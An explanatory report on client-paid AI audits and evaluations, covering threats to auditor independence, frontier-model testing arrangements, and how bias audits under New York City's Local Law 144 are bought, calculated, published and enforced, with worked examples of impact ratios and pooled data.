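# Client-paid AI audits and evaluations: how they work in practice and what the evidence shows

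## What is a client-paid AI audit, and how can the client influence it?

A client-paid AI audit, or auditee-pays audit, is an audit of an AI system or the organisation behind it, paid for by that organisation. The client usually chooses the auditor too. Most outside audits of algorithms take this form, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). Employers in New York City need bias audits of their automated hiring tools under Local Law 144, and large online platforms buy yearly audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) pay some of the outside groups that test those models. In each case, people who did not hire the auditor and cannot dismiss it, such as job applicants or regulators, have to decide how far to trust the result.

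### Audits, evaluations, assurance and certificates

An audit is a check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find security holes in software, and it need not end in a verdict on compliance. Assurance is an outside party's stated level of confidence that a claim or a set of controls meets its criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four such levels for frontier developers and places the best current practice at the lowest. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company supplies. At the top level, the auditor has done enough to rule out material deception by the company.

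Certification is a narrower check in which an outside body issues a certificate stating that an organisation's management system (the policies, roles and procedures it uses to run its work) meets a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. An accreditation body, UKAS in the United Kingdom, officially recognises certifiers as competent and impartial enough to issue certificates. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for such checks, treats a certificate as a statement that the requirements have been shown to be met. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the standard's caution that this statement does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

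Few writers distinguish between these terms. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) use "audit" to include exploratory evaluations and monitoring. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to companies as well as models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, prefers "third-party assessment". An "audit" announced in a press release may therefore be a few days of open-ended testing by outsiders, with no pass-or-fail standard.

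The labels for who does the checking are also inconsistent, but *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual convention. A company that examines its own product performs a first-party audit. A customer, or someone the customer hires, performs a second-party audit, typically to check that the product meets the contract. A nominally independent body engaged specifically as an auditor performs a third-party audit.

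The client-paid auditor fits this scheme awkwardly. It counts as a third party, but Raji and colleagues also distinguish internal from external oversight, and the contract with the client makes the same auditor internal under that distinction. Stein and colleagues put outsiders selected or paid by the developer in a separate category, between the developer's staff and fully independent bodies. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a scale from 0 to 3. Self-review scores 0, review by a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and review by a separate organisation paid by the client scores 2. An auditor scores 3 only if it has enforceable rights of access and someone other than the client appoints and pays it.

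None of these labels shows how independent a particular audit was. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself when the client picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and the findings have few consequences.

### From hiring to renewal

A client can influence an audit before testing begins. If it can choose its auditor, it can ask several firms how they would examine the system and hire the one whose method suits it best. The client doesn't have to say anything improper, because auditors notice when a firm known for harsh reports gets less work.

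The client and the auditor then agree on a fee. The crudest way for the client to influence the audit is a contingent fee, which depends on the result. OpenAI rules out such fees for its outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A fixed fee can still influence the audit because its size limits how many hours the auditor can spend. There can also be fee dependence, where one client supplies a large share of the auditor's income. Losing that client would hurt the auditor even if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

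An audit's scope is the systems, period, risks and questions it covers. If the scope is narrow, the report can be accurate but miss the main problem. For example, an auditor may find that a hiring tool treats men and women alike without checking whether its scores predict job performance. Raji and colleagues give two cases from the hiring industry. Pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tests, helped frame the auditors' questions in a "cooperative audit". HireVue, which sells video-interview software, controlled the scope of the audit it commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA.

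Within that scope, the client decides which models, data, documents and staff the auditor can access, and for how long. An evaluator with "black-box" access can send prompts and read the answers, while one with "white-box" access can also inspect the model's internal workings and look for faults that never surfaced in the answers. Time matters as much, and Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators of frontier models rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. After three days of testing, even an honest report of no serious problems is weak evidence that none exist.

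Most clients read the draft report before anyone else. This is reasonable, because auditors make factual mistakes and a report on a model's weaknesses may contain trade secrets or instructions for misuse. But discussing errors also gives the client a chance to argue that a serious finding should be rated moderate. Brundage and colleagues would still let the client respond, but only at set points, and would record its objections so that readers can see what the company disputed and how the auditor answered.

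The client may also control publication, and can then release the whole report, a flattering summary, or nothing. HireVue handled public communication about its audit through its own press operation. According to Raji and colleagues, it also required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results.

Finally, the client can decide whether to hire the auditor again. An auditor who hopes to return has a reason to be easy to work with from the first day. Banning contingent fees does not remove this incentive. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings.

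A developer can influence an audit through scope, access, draft review, publication and renewal even when it pays no fee. OpenAI offers all of its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credits for using its models, and some decline it. Its other terms, which it describes as general, require assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and let OpenAI review and approve what they publish. One contract excerpt requires written approval before any publication or disclosure and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. An unpaid evaluator who wants to test the next model also needs the developer's goodwill, which Brundage and colleagues identify as a source of implicit pressure. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models before or around release, can face these conditions whoever funds them.

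### Five threats to independence

Accountants have a standard vocabulary for such pressures. IESBA (2024), the international board that writes the profession's ethics code, sorts them into five threats:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the auditor's judgement. A small testing firm earns half its income from one developer and hesitates to report that a safeguard failed.
- Self-review: a firm checks work that it did or advised on. A consultancy designs a bank's controls for AI and a year later gives assurance on them.
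- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic. An evaluator who has worked with the same safety team through six model releases accepts an explanation that would not have satisfied it from strangers.
- Advocacy: the auditor promotes the client's position. A bias auditor speaks at the sales launch of the hiring tool it has just examined.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. A platform hints that a critical draft will cost the audit firm next year's contract.

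Under the code, accountants are expected to identify, evaluate and address each threat. IESBA's *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2012), an earlier edition, explains that people are less likely to assume anything unmentioned is allowed under this approach than under a list of forbidden acts. The code does not bind the many AI auditors who are not accountants. A threat also does not necessarily lead to a biased report. The testing firm with one big client may well report the failed safeguard anyway.

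### Why clients pay

The usual argument for having the client pay is strong. Through an audit, a developer may learn of a fault before it causes an expensive incident, reassure cautious customers, and gain evidence of reasonable care in case someone later sues. Brundage and colleagues list all of these benefits. It seems fair that whoever benefits from a check, and whose product made it necessary, should pay for it.

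The client can also consent to the audit, which gives the auditor more access. An outsider without permission sees only what the public sees, and may still face legal threats. Raji and colleagues recount a cease-and-desist order against New York University researchers who studied Facebook's advertising system. A contract gives the auditor documents, interviews and early versions of a model. Other sources of money are also limited. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that the companies would pay into.

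Careful developers also have a commercial reason to want a strict auditor. They spend more on safety than careless developers, but both can make the same claims in their marketing, and a trustworthy audit lets buyers tell them apart. This holds only if a careless developer cannot buy an equally good report from another auditor. If buyers cannot distinguish strict auditors from lenient ones, the careful developer gains nothing by paying for rigour and has a commercial reason to choose a lenient auditor instead.

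How much outsiders can correct for the client's influence depends on what they can read. The markets for AI audits and evaluations differ more in what outsiders can read than in how the work is paid for.

| Market | Who usually pays | Who usually chooses | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer or the software vendor | The employer or the vendor | The client; the public gets a summary of results |
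| Platform audits under the Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The platform and regulators; the public gets a version without confidential passages |
| Company-commissioned rights assessments | The company | The company | The company, which decides what to release |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation seeking the certificate | The same organisation | The client and the certifier; outsiders see the certificate |
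| Assurance by professional services firms | The client | The client | The client and any recipients it agrees with the firm |
| Evaluations of frontier models | The developer, philanthropists or governments | Often the developer, through its control of early access | The developer; the public may get a summary in the system card, the developer's document on a model's abilities and risks, or a report by the evaluator |

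### What would show that payment changes results

The best test would randomly assign equally skilled auditors to be paid by either the client or a common fund, then have both groups examine the same hiring tool or model with equal time and access. Researchers would also need to know the true answer, perhaps by planting faults in the system beforehand, so that they could tell which group was wrong if the results differed. Environmental regulation offers a model. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how industrial plants' auditors were assigned, paid and supervised. With these changes, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely cleared far fewer plants, and the plants then cut their emissions.

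Even a trial of that quality may not isolate the effect of the client paying the auditor. A reform that ends client payment usually also ends the client's choice of auditor, and often adds inspections, so any improvement can be attributed only to the combined changes.

Comparisons without random assignment are weaker evidence. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Familiarity would explain this, but the first visit might also have led suppliers to fix their problems.

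A contract clause that lets the client block publication proves that the client had that power, and an auditor's account of pressure is evidence that somebody used it. Drafts of a report come closer to proving influence if they show that a finding was removed after the client objected. They still do not show that the fee was the cause, because an unpaid evaluator who depends on the client for access might also have removed the finding.

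A run of favourable reports is the weakest evidence that auditors soften their findings for clients. Suppose that a hundred companies commission honest audits and thirty fail. If those thirty keep their reports private, the public sees seventy passes and no failures. Thin reports may also have causes other than client influence. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the British government's technology department (DSIT), says that skills shortages and the pace of AI development are holding back the quality of the assurance market. An auditor who lacks the skill to find a fault will miss it whoever pays.

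When a client-paid auditor publishes a damaging finding, it shows that payment doesn't always buy a favorable report, but we can infer little from it about the reports that were never published.

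## How is a bias audit bought under New York City's hiring law?

In 2020, before New York City required audits of hiring software, two vendors paid outsiders to audit theirs. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, and Pymetrics hired computer scientists at Northeastern University, on very different terms. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, leaves most of those terms to the buyer.

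### Two audits from before the law

HireVue's software scored job applicants on recorded video answers and psychometric games. ORCAA audited one use of it, ready-made assessments for early-career and campus hiring. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes the process as an extended conversation. The auditors interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then worked out with HireVue which concerns to address first. They did not analyse code or training data, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

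Accounts differ on who narrowed the scope of ORCAA's audit of HireVue. Raji and colleagues say HireVue controlled the scope. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said ORCAA had asked for a single use case and HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told The Markup that she could not comment, so the fullest account of the negotiation comes from HireVue, the client.

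ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue (2021) quoted this in a press release and called the audited case "representative". But ORCAA warned in its report that the case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business and that the audit was not comprehensive. HireVue's chief executive denied mischaracterising the results. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that the lack of legal standards had contributed to the problems critics saw. In the report, ORCAA defends the arrangement by saying that most companies commission no audit at all, and credits HireVue for volunteering.

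The audit prompted an analysis showing that HireVue's software set aside videos for human scoring at different rates across ethnic groups, mainly because of very short answers. HireVue changed how it handled such answers. ORCAA accepted the company's word that it had made this and other fixes.

Pymetrics has applicants play online games, and its models compare their play with that of the employer's successful staff. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe a "cooperative audit" whose scope the university and the company fixed by contract in March 2020. Its five questions all concerned whether Pymetrics did what it claimed:

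- Did the code correctly apply the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the top group's as a warning sign?
- Did the models use race or sex directly?
- Could a client slip biased data past the tests?
- Would the company's checks catch human error or malice?
- Could the way it cleaned data mislead the tests?

The auditors agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance. Wilson said in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) that this was a matter for cognitive scientists.

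The auditors had a lot of freedom within those limits. They read the source code and kept their tests secret from Pymetrics. They also tried, unsuccessfully, to get the system to approve a biased model by feeding it manipulated data. They concluded that Pymetrics had passed, subject to the agreed limits.

The team knew that taking Pymetrics' money would raise doubts. It argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, people without other funding could not do them, and that unpaid work would exploit the graduate students involved. The team therefore accepted payment as a grant to the university, and received all of it before delivering the findings. Pymetrics could review drafts and had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly, but the auditors kept the final say over the text. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson also posted the contract, the budget and a non-compete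 agreement that barred the lead auditor from working for Pymetrics' competitors. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) notes that the final report omits one section at the company's request because the section described proprietary methods.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares the two cases and notes that both auditors took payment, but the more thorough audit came from academics who had other sources of income. This fits the idea that relying on client fees weakens an audit, but two cases can't establish that, and the auditors also differed in training and method. ORCAA's approach centres on interviews, whoever the client is.

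Companies that volunteered for audits were probably not typical either. O'Neil told The Markup that ORCAA most often lost work because lawyers feared finding a problem that the company could not fix. When the law requires an audit, an employer with that fear has to buy one anyway or stop using the tool.

### Which tools need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website before using the tool. It must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

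The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if that output is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this phrase to three situations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023): the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight therefore needs no audit, as long as the score never overrules other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of the software falls under the rule, and researchers have since linked that discretion to the law's limited effect.

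The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000 for the missing audit alone. Failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation.

### Who may sell one

The department defines an independent auditor as "a person or group that is capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on every issue within the audit's scope. An auditor is not independent if it:

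- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the vendor or with an employer or agency that seeks to use the tool;
- has "a direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in any of them at any point during the audit.

The only workable reading of the rule is that an ordinary audit fee does not count as a "financial interest", although the department never states this outright. The rule does not define the term or mention the fee. The clause concerns an interest *in* the employer or vendor, which most naturally means a stake such as shares, and a fee for a service gives the auditor no stake. The department's example also assumes a commissioned audit, in which an employer asks its vendor for an audit and the vendor takes data to an independent auditor. If an ordinary fee disqualified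 the auditor, someone other than the employer or vendor would have to pay, and the law creates no fund for this.

The rule also doesn't ban contingent fees or limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. An auditor could take a job with the vendor the day after finishing the report. The definition includes no test for deciding whether an auditor is capable of impartial judgement, though someone could argue that an auditor paid only for good results is not. The city doesn't require safeguards like the Northeastern team's, which included payment before the findings and a published contract.

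Auditors do not need a licence or any set qualification. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. During the consultation, one member of the public objected to this gap in a comment on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), arguing that auditors have their own economic interests, might favour large clients, and should be regulated as auditors in other industries are.

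### Who buys it, and with whose data

The employer is responsible for ensuring that an audit exists, but the vendor can commission it and gather the data, so one audit can serve many customers. The auditing firm BABL AI (2025) examined a tool from the vendor Harver, and the bank Standard Chartered posted the summary on its website. BABL AI describes its task as giving an opinion on the company's assertions about bias testing. Its *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)*, for another vendor, makes the company responsible for ensuring that the testing meets the criteria and that its documents are accurate.

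Sharing an audit spreads the cost. But the auditor's client may then be a vendor trying to sell the tool, while the employer that would pay the fine does not deal directly with the auditor.

The rules normally require historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. An employer may use an audit based on other employers' records if it has never used the tool, or if it has given its own records to the auditor. The other employers do not have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

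If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined statistical significance for this purpose, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where the data came from and why the auditor needed it. An employer with three years of ample records can't use test data, but it can choose whether the audit covers its records alone or pooled with other employers' records.

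Under the guidance, buyers can also limit historical data to a region or period, as long as the audit explains why. Auditors may not guess an applicant's race or sex. They leave applicants whose race or sex is unknown out of the calculations and report how many there were.

Finally, the auditor may leave out of the impact ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must justify the omission and still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In the department's own example, only one ratio falls below 0.8, the ratio of 0.789 for Native American or Alaska Native women. The auditor could omit it because these women number only 17 of 2,571 applicants. The rule has a sound statistical reason, since one decision can change the ratio for such a small group substantially. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their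 ratio to about 0.90.

### How the auditor calculates the impact ratio

For tools that select people or sort them into categories, the auditor uses two formulas:

Selection rate = people selected in a group ÷ applicants in that group

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.80. The auditor calculates these ratios separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The Pymetrics audit had left out the combinations.

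Many tools give a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor first finds the median score of the whole sample and then calculates:

Scoring rate = people in a group who score above the median ÷ all people scored in that group

Impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

The median may be far from the employer's cutoff score. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. The company Holistic AI raised a related concern in its comment on the draft rule, that scores clustered around two separate peaks could make this measure misleading.

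### How pooling can hide a disparity

Suppose that two employers use the same tool and the vendor commissions one audit of their combined records.

| Data | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Lower group's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 240 of 800 (30%) | 264 of 800 (33%) | 0.91 |
| Pooled | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 324 of 1,000 (32.4%) | 0.95 |

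The tool selects 40 fewer people from group 2 than from group 1 at employer A, and 24 more at employer B. Pooling the two employers' records leaves a gap of only 16 people among 2,000 applicants, which hides the disparity at employer A.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for A's result. A standard check divides the difference between two selection rates by the amount of random variation to expect:

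z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more is statistically significant. It is about 4.1 for A and about 0.8 for the pooled data, where the difference in selection rates could easily be due to chance.

The rules allow all of this. A can rely on the pooled audit because the audit includes A's records, and A's website has to show only the pooled ratio of 0.95. The summary must explain where the data came from, but it doesn't have to break the results down by employer. Pooling also has a legitimate use, since an employer with 30 applicants a year can't learn much from its own records.

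The same thing happens in real hiring data. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications that Pymetrics' models had screened for 156 employers. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers also examined each position separately, counting a disparity only if the ratio was below 0.8 and statistically significant. They found such a disparity against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The figures cover only applicants who reported their race, and most did not.

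This doesn't contradict the Northeastern audit, which checked whether models passed the four-fifths rule on a reference group before release and left Pymetrics' yearly checks on real applicants out of scope. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately, as federal guidelines do. They note that New York's guidance does not address the difference between measuring positions separately and merging their data, and that the city's example appears to merge all the data.

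### No pass mark

The department says its calculations are consistent with the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, but it did not adopt the 0.8 threshold or any other. In one of its examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, because the law requires no particular action after an audit.

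Employers cannot fail the audit, but they still have a reason to prefer a high ratio. Federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Evidence of a disparity can be enough to start an investigation, although it does not prove that the employer broke the law. As written, the law requires only the most recent audit to appear on the website, so employer A could commission an audit of its own records, get 0.60, then buy a pooled audit and post 0.95 instead.

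## What do the published New York bias audits show?

New York City keeps no public register of bias audits, so researchers had to search websites one at a time for what employers had posted. They could find only the reports that someone had chosen to publish.

### How many employers posted an audit

The first large search took place in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and candidate notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The other 124 had posted four audits and one notice in total. Of all 391 employers, 11 had posted both an audit and a notice.

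The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search, which probably raised the count. But the students never applied for a job, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

An employer that has posted nothing may not be breaking the law. It may use no automated tool, or it may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool because the score never outweighs other factors. It may also not have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have put the audit on an obscure page, or have bought an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They can count employers that comply but can't say how many break the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research*,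 a summary by one of the study's partners, adds that it is unclear how anyone would find out if a hiring manager gave the score more weight in practice than the company admits.

Consumer Reports also wrote to the employers to check the findings. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied an audit. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Another employer in the study had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer above it that the law did not cover its tool.

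Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found more reports in a longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits*. Over 18 months, they collected 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job position separately. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so this gap doesn't measure violations either.

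The researchers probably missed some reports, and others disappeared while they were searching. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

### What the reports contain

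Three firms produced more than half of the 44 reports: Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group with 20% each, and BABL AI with 16%. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors in all.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the data source in the remaining 9%. Some of the test data had little to do with hiring. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. In BABL AI's 2024 audit of HackerRank's image analysis system, every group had the same selection rate in the test data.

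The problem with historical data was that readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. DCI's audits of HireVue tools on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying results. The employers may have legally pooled their data, but a job applicant reading Pfizer's page can't learn from it how the tool treats applicants to Pfizer.

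Most audits also left out some applicants. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the race or sex of at least some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by supposing that every unidentified applicant belonged to a single group:

Lowest possible rate = people selected ÷ (known applicants + unidentified applicants)

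Highest possible rate = (people selected + unidentified applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unidentified applicants)

Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 45 of 100 women, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 30% (45 of 150) and their impact ratio to 0.60. If the tool had instead selected those 50 women, the ratio would be about 1.27.

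In audits that gave the number of unidentified applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which the researchers accept is unlikely to hold. When they assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the identified ones, the share fell to 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools were biased, but a published ratio of 0.90 is much less informative when the auditor doesn't know the race or sex of half the applicants.

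The two studies report low ratios at different rates, in large part because they use different units. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found nine below 0.8 among 386, taken from 13 distinct reports. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Each report contains dozens of ratios, so the nine low ones that Wright and colleagues found could come from as many as nine of the 13 reports. The later study is also larger, and it counts an employer ten times if the employer posted audits for ten positions.

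The larger study found low ratios in comparisons by race and by race and sex combined, but not by sex alone. The researchers treated each breakdown as a separate set of results, and 23% of these sets had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a tool had favoured white applicants over a non-white group by that margin. The rest followed no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios may reflect chance in small groups. The smallest groups often have no published ratio. In the 13 earlier reports, auditors used the 2% rule to omit 20% of the ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

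### How auditors differ

The city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group, so no impact ratio can exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools, and DCI's reports describe a method of aggregating data that sometimes compares groups against one that doesn't have the highest rate.

The choice of comparison group can move a result across the 0.8 line. Suppose a tool selects 60% of group A, 50% of group B and 45% of group C. Group C's ratio is 0.75 when compared with A, as the city's formula requires, but 0.90 when compared with B. An auditor may have a sound reason for departing from the formula, such as avoiding a comparison with a tiny group that happened to do well. The published reports do not show that DCI's method helped its clients overall.

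Auditors also differ in how they describe their results. The city sets no pass mark, but one auditor, BABL AI, stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues cite its reports on a matching model from the vendor Eightfold as examples. They found no published BABL AI audit that recorded a failure in any respect.

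That could mean that the firm is lenient, that its clients fixed problems before the final report, or that clients with failures kept them private. Carelessness could also explain some of the defects in the wider sample. In some reports, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants given in the same table, an error with no obvious benefit to the client.

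The rules allow such differences. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Almost all of the 13 reports with a 2024 successor had the same auditor both times. The one visible change was at the vendor Covey, which went from Conductor AI to Idiro Analytics. Clients shopping for lenient auditors might change firms after a bad result, so this continuity is weak evidence against shopping. It is weak because a client could have compared auditors before the first audit, and one unhappy with its results could have stopped publishing.

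### What auditors said about clients and vendors

Interviews show some of what happens before an audit report is published online. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) invited 42 people and interviewed 16 between July and December 2023, including auditors, lawyers and consultants who prepared companies for audits. Some firms with published audits declined to take part. The interviews therefore show what can happen in this market, but not how often it happens.

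Many of the auditors' complaints were about data. One auditor called the software vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and said they had to be aggressive to get records from it. Others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors blocked access. In these cases, the party withholding the data was not paying for the audit, and the employer needed the vendor's cooperation as much as the auditor did. When the vendor commissions the audit, it controls both the money and the records.

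One auditor said that some employers were "frugal" with their data at first but gave full access once the early results indicated a problem. This may often be simple cooperation, but it can also skew results in the client's favour, even when nobody has altered the data. If a small sample makes a biased tool look fair by chance, nobody asks for more data and the error stands, whereas a false sign of bias prompts the client to supply the data that corrects it.

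Another auditor described clients reacting to bad news in stages, from denial ("we must have given you the wrong data or something like that") to acceptance. The same auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone auditing in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". That auditor and others said they would never do this.

Some auditors reported that others in the field still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city prohibits this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women because that is roughly the national split.

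The people interviewed disagreed about what made an auditor independent. Two thought that being paid for the audit might compromise independence. Several wanted more flexibility, and one argued that working closely with clients on their record-keeping allowed a better audit. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers did their early audits in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent. The city's definition rules that out, which suggests that these employers misread the rule or expected nobody to check.

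Interviewees also defended the law. One compared it to a first pancake, which is always bad but has to come before the better ones. Another said that audits had got clients to write down how their systems worked and discuss them across the company. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the auditing firm Eticas, also treat the law as a model to improve on. They think other cities should do better on matters such as data reliability and which demographic groups an audit covers.

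### Audits that clients bought and did not post

The most direct evidence of selective publication also comes from auditors. Wright and colleagues, drawing on the interviews for *Auditing Work*, report that multiple audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. They do not say how many clients did this or what the audits contained. In the same interviews, people in the industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule.

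In one case, an employer posted a report with impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories and later took it down, but researchers had archived a copy. The employer did not answer their questions. It may have removed the report because it no longer used the tool in New York.

An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fine for not posting an audit could reach $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day. A discrimination suit could cost more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would give plaintiffs a starting point for their case. Lawyers may therefore advise a client that breaking the posting rule is safer, especially if the city is unlikely to notice.

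The published ratios alone can't show how often employers withhold audits with low ratios. If 53% of all completed audits contained a low ratio and employers posted audits regardless of the results, 53% of the published audits would contain one, which is the share Gerchick and colleagues found. But if 70 of every 100 completed audits contained a low ratio, and employers posted half of those and all of the other 30, the public would see 65 audits. Of these, 35 would contain a low ratio, or 54%, which is almost the same share as in the first case.

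The 53% figure shows that employers do not publish only clean results. It also weakens an argument that Wright and colleagues made from the first 13 reports, that the scarcity of low ratios was itself a sign of suppression. They acknowledged that their data could not prove this. The auditors' accounts of unposted reports remain better evidence of suppression.

### What the city checked

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then commissioner of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The department had received few complaints, and Mayuga described its approach as "education-first".

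The New York State Comptroller examined the department's record from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a report in December 2025. The department had reviewed bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

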